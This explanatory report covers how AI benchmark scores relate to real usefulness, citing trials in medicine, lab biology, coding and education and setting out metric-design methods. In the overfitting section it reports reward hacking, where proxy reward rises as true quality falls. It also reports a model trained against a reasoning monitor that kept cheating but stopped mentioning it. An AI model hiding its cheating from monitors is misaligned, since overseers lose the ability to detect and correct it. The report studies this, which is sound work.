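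The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind the rise of deep learning in 2012. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models' accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but their rankings largely do. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise found that changing the mix of test data affected rankings less than absolute performance.

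This is good evidence that years of tuning on one benchmark did not lead researchers to the wrong designs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of leaked questions, because retraining from scratch removes anything a particular model had memorised. Inflation preserves a ranking only if it raises all the scores by similar amounts, but one company may have trained on the test material when its rival did not.

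Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight systems that appear on two benchmarks for making programs run faster. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. Rescoring one benchmark's results with a rule like the other's reduced this to 6 and raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.45 to 0.76. The difference in scoring rules clearly caused part of the disagreement, but eight systems are too few for a firm estimate.

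Even a correct ranking is not enough for some decisions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which a builder uses to check whether a system is improving, from absolute scores, which are needed to decide whether it is safe to allow. A hospital that knows only which of three sepsis alarms is best can't decide whether to switch any of them on.

### Signs of overfitting, and some defences

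Evaluators can't tell from the optimised score alone when optimisation has started to make a system worse. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. Evaluators therefore need a second measurement, and the clearest sign of a problem is that the two diverge as training continues.

Another sign of over-optimisation is a large drop in score on new questions of the same kind. The new questions may simply be harder, so it helps to compare the drop with that of other systems. If most models lose 2 points and one loses 7, that model's old score is suspect. Comparing outputs from early and late in training can also help. Answers that keep getting longer, or that all start with the same cheerful opening, suggest that the system has found something the scorer rewards.

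A hidden test set prevents direct training on the questions, but its scores become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a system on 500 hidden questions, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the best will score about 83% by chance. Testing the winner once on new questions removes this inflation, so the organiser should limit the number of attempts and keep some questions back for a final test.

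A second metric kept out of training can catch faults that the first metric misses, but only if the two have different weaknesses. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, the user ratings had the same weaknesses as the first metric. A model grader is better paired with human review of a small sample than with another model grader from the same company.

Using the second metric for selection as well can improve the choice, but it leaves the developer with no independent check on the winner. In the example with 100 candidates, averaging two metrics with independent errors and choosing the highest average would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to about 2.0. Baker and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor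 no longer caught it.

Developers who train on a reward model can also replace it regularly. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model k times during training would add b × d × ln k to the final gold reward. Their calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, but they did not test this assumption.

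## Whether scores predict usefulness in practice

A second metric kept out of training still measures only the system. Testing whether the system is useful requires measuring the results of people who use it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare their results. If people chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might choose the system and make it look more useful than it is.

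A trial shows whether a score predicts usefulness only if the system has also taken a test of the same skill. Testing the system alone on the trial's task helps too. Suppose a model scores 90% on an exam and gets 60% of the trial's cases right by itself, while people get 45% right with the model and 40% without it. The drop from 90% to 60% means that the exam was a poor proxy for the cases. The drop from 60% to 45% comes from the interaction between the model and its users, so a better exam would not remove it. The model's benefit is the five-point difference between people with and without it, which can't be calculated from the model's own scores.

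### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial with all of these measurements. Between August and October 2024, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The participants read descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home, named the conditions they suspected, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each group gave 600 answers, and doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

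| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's answer, on average (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

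Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a worse result than that of the group using its usual sources. The four groups did about equally well at choosing the course of action, and 43% of their answers were right overall.

Part of the loss came from incomplete descriptions of symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message included only some of the important symptoms. Further losses came when people chose among the model's suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and the participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,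 but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

There seem to be two failures here. The models knew the conditions, as the exam indicated, but that knowledge was lost in conversation. Even alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so an exam on diagnosis was also a poor test of how well they judged urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which a newer product, ChatGPT Health, also judged urgency poorly, underestimating it in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

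Simulating the participants would have hidden the problem. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. A chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers might help. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that 130 users preferred such a chatbot to an ordinary one, but that doesn't show they made better decisions.

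### Trials in which medical AI helped

Users with some medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students probably knew which details to give the model. The trial also used written cases instead of real patients, and written cases are close to the exam questions that models answer well.

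*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist, so they don't have to guess which symptoms matter, and then writes the specialist a report. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists also rated the coordination of care higher, at 3.69 compared with 1.73. Both results are useful to a crowded clinic, but they don't show that patients recovered faster.

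*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that did follow patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and gave 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, a tool built on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The tool read each patient's record as the officer typed it and offered advice.

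| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis | 1.74 times as high | |
| Odds of an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 times as high | |
| Median satisfaction score | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Experts who read a sample of 2,000 records found that the tool improved diagnoses and plans, but it did not measurably improve patients' health. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that took part, chose the first result for its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Both results are correct, but a patient would care more about the one on health.

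The tool may still have reduced treatment failures. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, each failure avoided cost about $8 in model fees. Treatment failures are too rare in these clinics for the trial to have detected an effect of that size. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

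The officers also did not fully follow much of the tool's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of those cases. A better medical benchmark would not have predicted this, because it would have tested the model's answers and not whether officers acted on them.

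*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found the evidence highly uncertain. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving. Some studies also tested the AI alone, and clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry that a model that answers virology questions well might help an untrained person make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the production of a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without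 AI, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The researchers had picked these models, which included OpenAI's o3, for their scores on biology benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 had scored 43.8% and expert virologists 22.1%. Yet only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Those rates represent four people and five people, so the trial is weak evidence of a difference in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it.

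Partial results looked better for AI. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. This difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). At that ratio, if 20% of novices would succeed without AI, about 28% would succeed with it.

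The biology tests were partly the wrong measure of usefulness in the lab, because experts had written the questions in technical language and none required hands-on work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to handle cells and a chatbot mostly describes it. Part of the problem was how people used the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, although the researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark.

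Hong and colleagues conclude that scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a laboratory. That seems right for novices using the models in the study. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because results could improve with newer models, better tools or more practised users.

### Programmers' speed and the software they release

Trials of AI coding tools have found both large gains and losses. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers raced to write a simple web server from scratch, and those with GitHub's Copilot finished about 56% faster. The task suits an AI tool because the code is short, common and easy to check.

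METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied AI use in real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62% on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

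The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they were saving 20 minutes while losing 19. A company that surveyed them would have concluded that the tool was worth buying. They may have misjudged the effect because the work felt easier, or because they didn't count the time they spent waiting and correcting the AI's code.

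SWE-bench Verified tests a model working alone, so its scores don't measure how much faster the model makes developers who already know the code and have high standards.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured, since developers would tend to hold back the tasks where AI helps most.

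Faster coding also doesn't guarantee more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a mandate to double output and found that pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Those changes have to be reviewed, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

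In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The measured gains were smaller for measures closer to a product that somebody wants. Comparing code with releases within this study is more convincing than comparing results across the other studies, which had different tools and people.

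A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while review, testing and planning take as long as before. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can make about 30% more releases. Other possible explanations are that programmers are writing code they would not have bothered with before, or putting more into each release.

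### Practice scores and exam scores

In education, a tool can improve a student's current work and still leave the student worse off. In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 was an ordinary chatbot, and the other had instructions from teachers to give hints without revealing the answer. The students then took an exam without AI.

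| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they misjudged the tool much as the developers in METR's study did. Because both chatbots used the same model, no benchmark score for GPT-4 could have predicted which would harm learning. Practice scores were also a poor guide, since they were higher with either chatbot than with ordinary practice, but neither chatbot raised exam results.

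Later trials of AI tutoring had better results. In 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class with active exercises. The students took the test right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later. In a small British trial the same year, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM, a model built for teaching. Their students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. These studies suggest that the harm in Turkey came from giving students the answers, rather than from AI itself.

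### When better scores go with better results

Benchmark scores carry information about general ability. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that one underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores across a set of common benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark is therefore likely to do well on others, although a test's format can distort the ranking, as Desai and colleagues found. Scores can also track what users prefer. In 2024, Jinjie Ni and colleagues built MixEval by matching existing benchmark questions to questions that people ask online, and its ranking of models correlated at 0.96 with Arena's. This is strong evidence about what users prefer, but votes are a limited measure of how much a model benefits them.

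Fewer studies measure people's results directly. In 2024, Ali Merali had 300 professional translators work with language models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished about 12% faster and got higher grades. The study linked these gains to computing power rather than benchmark scores, but the two usually rise together. Translation may be an especially favourable case, since a translator can see at once whether a draft helps.

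The trials that found little benefit also go out of date quickly, and old trials are a better guide to how people use AI than to what it can do. The Oxford results appeared about 16 months after the last participant had answered, and the Kenyan ones nearly a year after the last patient enrolled. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, and OpenAI says its models' performance on HealthBench, the test of medical advice, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. A better model could have given the clinics better advice, though the officers would not necessarily have followed it.

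### Testing the case against benchmarks

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that AI systems with high benchmark scores are often not useful in practice. They call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence for any system with serious consequences. They base this on 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, in which they find three recurring faults: evaluators measure a convenient proxy, measure only the short term, or report an average that hides harm to some groups.

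The trials support the claim that high scores are not sufficient for usefulness. Members of the public got no benefit from models that passed medical exams, and experienced developers lost time with a model that scored well on programming. The Turkish trial is a clear example of the second fault. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the problem is systematic, because a collection of failures can't show how often high scores lead to useful products. Measuring that would take a sample of systems chosen before anyone knew whether they were useful.

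Several of the 28 cases are not about generative AI, and some show a narrower problem than a failure of benchmarks. Epic's sepsis model also did badly on ordinary metrics once outsiders calculated them on patients in Michigan. In another case, a study found security weaknesses in about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote. The study used programming tasks selected because they invite such weaknesses, so it was in effect a second benchmark that detected security weaknesses the first had missed.

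The claim that a high score is necessary for usefulness is harder to defend. GPT-4o scored half as well as o3 on HealthBench and still improved the records in Kenya. A model needs some minimum ability to be useful, but nobody has shown what score corresponds to it, and the minimum will depend on the workflow.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility directly, as

utility = what the person can do after using the system − what the person could do before.

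Each term is a list of results, such as speed, accuracy and the ability to work unaided, which evaluators report separately for each kind of user. The "before" can be the person's performance at an earlier date or their unaided performance at the same time. The choice matters because a student needs to know what she can do later without help, while a translator who will always have the tool may care only about her work with it. Comparing with an earlier date also requires a control group, since students usually improve over a school term anyway.

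Such measurements are expensive, so Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users for part of the work. The Oxford trial gives reason for caution, because its simulated patients did much better than real people and struggled with different cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that simulators alone can't certify usefulness and should first be checked against data from real users. They illustrate the method with an invented programming assistant that helps senior engineers and harms junior ones. Nobody has yet shown that a simulator checked in this way would have predicted the result of a trial like those in Oxford or Kenya.

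## How to assemble and report a set of metrics

Few organisations can afford a trial like those in Oxford or Kenya before they choose an AI system. Cheaper measurements can still lead to a good choice if the organisation decides beforehand what each one is for. The table lists the steps in order and shows what a fictional broadband company might write at each. The company already has an assistant that answers customers' questions and is considering two newer models, A and B.

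| Step | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Name the decision | Which system will answer customers from January |
| Choose one primary metric tied to it | Cost of failures per 1,000 questions, at $6 for each hand-over to staff and $60 for each piece of wrong advice |
| Add guard metrics with limits | No dangerous advice in 600 questions about electrical faults; an average customer rating of at least 4.0 out of 5 |
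| Choose the baseline | The present assistant |
| Fix the scoring rules before seeing results | What counts as resolved, who marks it, and how to treat customers who stop replying |
| Estimate uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval for the difference in cost |
| Read a sample of outputs | 100 conversations from each system |
| Check against an outcome in use | Customers who get in touch again within two weeks |
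| Set a date to revise | In six months, or sooner if the model changes |

The primary metric ranks the systems. A guard metric can only rule a system out, so a good result on it doesn't raise a system's rank. Singapore AISI recommends using guard metrics for failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. If such a failure turns up in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again. A system that gives no dangerous advice in 600 questions could still give it up to about 0.5% of the time.

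Evaluators have to write the scoring rules before they see the results because many cases are ambiguous. If a customer stops replying, the problem may be solved or the customer may have given up. An evaluator who had already seen the results and preferred model A could easily persuade themselves that silence means success.

Volunteers then ask each system the same 1,000 past questions without knowing which system they are using. They rate each conversation before learning whether the advice was right.

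| Per 1,000 questions (invented) | Present assistant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved correctly | 520 | 700 | 640 |
| Wrong advice | 30 | 80 | 25 |
| Handed to staff | 450 | 220 | 335 |
| Average rating | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Cost of failures | $4,500 | $6,120 | $3,510 |

Each system ranks first on a different metric. The current assistant has the highest rating, perhaps because people like talking to staff. Model A resolves the most cases, and model B has the lowest cost of failures. A manager who chose by resolution rate would pick A, which costs $2,610 more per 1,000 questions than B.

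The company can choose between A and B without being sure that wrong advice costs $60. Model A hands over 115 fewer cases than B and gives 55 more wrong answers, so A is cheaper only if a wrong answer costs less than about $12.50. This is the reasoning behind net benefit. B has fewer failures of both kinds than the present assistant, so it costs less, whatever the price of each kind of failure. The company should report the counts as well as the cost, so that readers with different prices can recalculate the total.

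### The uncertainty of a difference

Model B saved $990 over the present assistant, but a different set of 1,000 questions would have given a different figure. Both systems answered the same questions, so the company can compare them question by question, which is called a paired comparison.

| | B resolves it | B hands it over | B gives wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assistant resolves it | 496 | 20 | 4 |
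| Present assistant hands it over | 137 | 310 | 3 |
| Present assistant gives wrong advice | 7 | 5 | 18 |

For each question, the company subtracts B's cost from the present assistant's. The difference is zero for the 824 questions on which both had the same result, $6 for the 137 that only B resolved without staff, and −$60 for the 4 that B alone got wrong after the present assistant had resolved them. The 1,000 differences average $0.99, with a standard deviation of $8.22. The confidence interval is

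average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of questions),

which is $0.48 to $1.50 per question, or $480 to $1,500 per 1,000 questions. The saving is therefore unlikely to be luck.

If each system had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, the interval would have been $130 to $1,850. Pairing cancels much of the variation that arises because some questions are hard for any system. Without pairing, the company would need nearly three times as many questions for the same precision.

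The difference is clear here even though the two separate intervals overlap ($3,870 to $5,130 for the present assistant and $2,920 to $4,100 for B). Readers often compare only the separate intervals and conclude from an overlap that there is no real difference.

### Reading the conversations and checking in use

A confidence interval doesn't account for marking mistakes. Suppose someone rereads 100 of the conversations marked as resolved by B and finds wrong advice in 3 of them. At that rate, about 19 of B's 640 successes are errors. Counting them as errors would raise B's cost by about $1,150 to $4,660, which is more than the present assistant's recorded $4,500. But if markers missed errors at the same rate for the present assistant, its true cost would be about $5,440 and B would still cost less. The company can't tell which costs less without rereading a sample of conversations from both.

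The volunteers were not real customers with a broken connection, so the next check is a live trial that randomly assigns customers to B or the present assistant. If about one customer in eight contacts the company again within two weeks, the company would need about 17,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in that rate. A smaller trial could still reveal a serious problem.

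Singapore AISI advises monitoring after release too, since a system's behaviour can change with the software and people around it. The company can keep its test questions and rerun them after each update. It should also decide in advance what will trigger an early review, such as wrong advice in more than 4% of a monthly sample.

### Weighted means and win rates

A public index's readers want different things, so it combines scores from many benchmarks rather than using the broadband company's costs. The simplest way is a weighted mean, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores in these categories as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average to its total of 26.0. A laboratory would care more about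 the science score of 13.0 than about the total.

Giving metrics equal weights in an average doesn't give them equal influence. If two models differ by 40 points in coding and 4 in science, coding affects the gap between their averages ten times as much as science does.

A mean win rate avoids mixing scales. For each task, the evaluator calculates the share of the other models that a model beats, then averages these shares over all tasks. However, the order of two models can depend on a third model's scores. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

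| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Task 2 | 71 | 68 | 50 |
| Task 3 | 66 | 64 | 40 |
| Task 4 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Task 5 | 45 | 62 | 52 |
| Mean win rate, all three models | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Mean win rate without Z | 60% | 40% | |

Y leads when the table includes all three models, but X leads when Z is removed, even though X and Y haven't changed. Z beats X on the last two tasks and never beats Y, so including Z helps Y. A company could exploit this by entering a weak model of its own. The plain average puts Y ahead of X with or without Z (67.8 against 62.4), because it accounts for how much each model wins by.

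### An ability fitted across benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats benchmark scores as signs of one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

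Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests if the tests overlap enough. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, and each estimate comes with a 90% interval.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test and says it reflects a broad capability rather than specific skills. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its field. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and it may shift slightly when Epoch adds data about other models. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including their vulnerability to developers optimising for them. Epoch runs some tests itself to reduce the effect of companies publishing only their best results.

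A model's score on an index also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model could score 160 on the mathematics version of the index and 155 on the general one. Someone who needs a model for mathematics should use the mathematics score.

Epoch also says that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The objection matters for claims about how fast AI is improving, but much less for a buyer, who mainly needs to know which of two models is better.

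### How new versions move the models

Artificial Analysis often changes its index, and the scores can change a lot as a result. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*, version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50 in January 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. In September, under version 4.3, it scored 51. New rivals had overtaken it by then, but the 12-point drop in its own score must be due to the harder tests.

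Version changes can also alter the gap between two models. OODAloop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* described GPT-6 Astra's first results on the index as similar to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September, Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol and second to Claude Fable 5.1. In version 4.3, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1 at 53.

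Version 4.3 replaced tests that carried only 15% of the weight. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, measures work done through a computer's command line. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol scored 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, that difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead.

The company had good reasons for these changes. Models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the old tests, and version 4.2 doubled the weight of tests with private material to 40%, which makes the index harder to game. But a buyer who compares a score from August with one from September may mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models, so anyone who reports an index score should give the version.

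Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in price. In version 4.3, Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and Astra cost $3.26. Further down the ranking, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash both scored 42 but cost $1.40 and $0.25 per task, respectively.

### The case for one number

A buyer has to rank the candidates, and a table of separate results doesn't do that. Publishing many metrics also lets a seller quote whichever is favourable. Comparing two equally good systems on ten independent metrics gives a 40% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant. A team improving a product can base its decisions on only a few metrics, since most changes will raise some and lower others.

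Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, so a single index may also lose less information than one would expect. Artificial Analysis claims that its index is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric, but accepts that it may not suit every use.

These are good arguments for having one primary metric, and they still hold when guards are added. The primary metric still ranks the acceptable systems, and naming it in advance prevents anyone from picking a favourable one later. The team uses it to guide decisions and checks the guards only for breaches. Unlike a weighted mean, this design doesn't let a strength make up for an unacceptable fault.

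AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks that involve several business applications, applies guards within each task by giving a model zero if it does something forbidden, however many objectives it completed. Astra scored 68.5%, but completed every objective without a breach on only 41.6% of tasks. As with rubric scores, a model can still have a high average despite a few disastrous breaches, so a buyer would need a separate limit on the rate of such breaches.

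The main weakness of this design is that someone must set the limits. The broadband company required an average rating of at least 4.0. A limit of 4.2 would have excluded model B, and since A's failures cost more than the present assistant's, the company would have kept the present assistant and missed the $990 saving. The test results can't show which limit is right. People who deal with the consequences, such as the complaints manager, should help set it, and the company should report whether a slightly different limit would have changed its choice.

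When a metric has a pass/fail limit, a tiny difference can decide whether a system passes, so ratings need confidence intervals as much as costs do. An evaluation should also have few guard metrics, because each one adds another chance for a satisfactory system to fail through bad luck. If that chance is 5% for each of ten independent guards, the system has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

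### How people use leaderboards

Many people who choose models seem to rely on leaderboards less than the attention to them suggests. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, five of whom had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models. Seven relied heavily on trying models themselves, and some were content with one that was good enough. Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight used leaderboards as rough guides despite distrusting them, but their tally lists only three who used one to narrow down their options. Pressure to use the top model came mainly from reviewers of papers on language processing, and interviewees in other fields reported none.

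Five of the eight wanted scores for separate tasks. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such scores can differ. They sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. The rankings for some topics, such as home maintenance, were almost the same as the overall ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

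Some votes gave little information about quality. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

Jung and colleagues then built a tool that recalculates the ranking when a user selects topics and changes their weights. Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI used it to choose a model for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they cared about. Another found many irrelevant questions in a broad category and removed them. A third ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes.

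Participants said the tool helped them justify a choice, but the sessions lasted only 45 minutes and nobody checked whether the chosen models worked better. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. The tool updates the ranking as the weights change, so a user could keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model comes first. Writing down the weights before looking at the ranking would make that harder.
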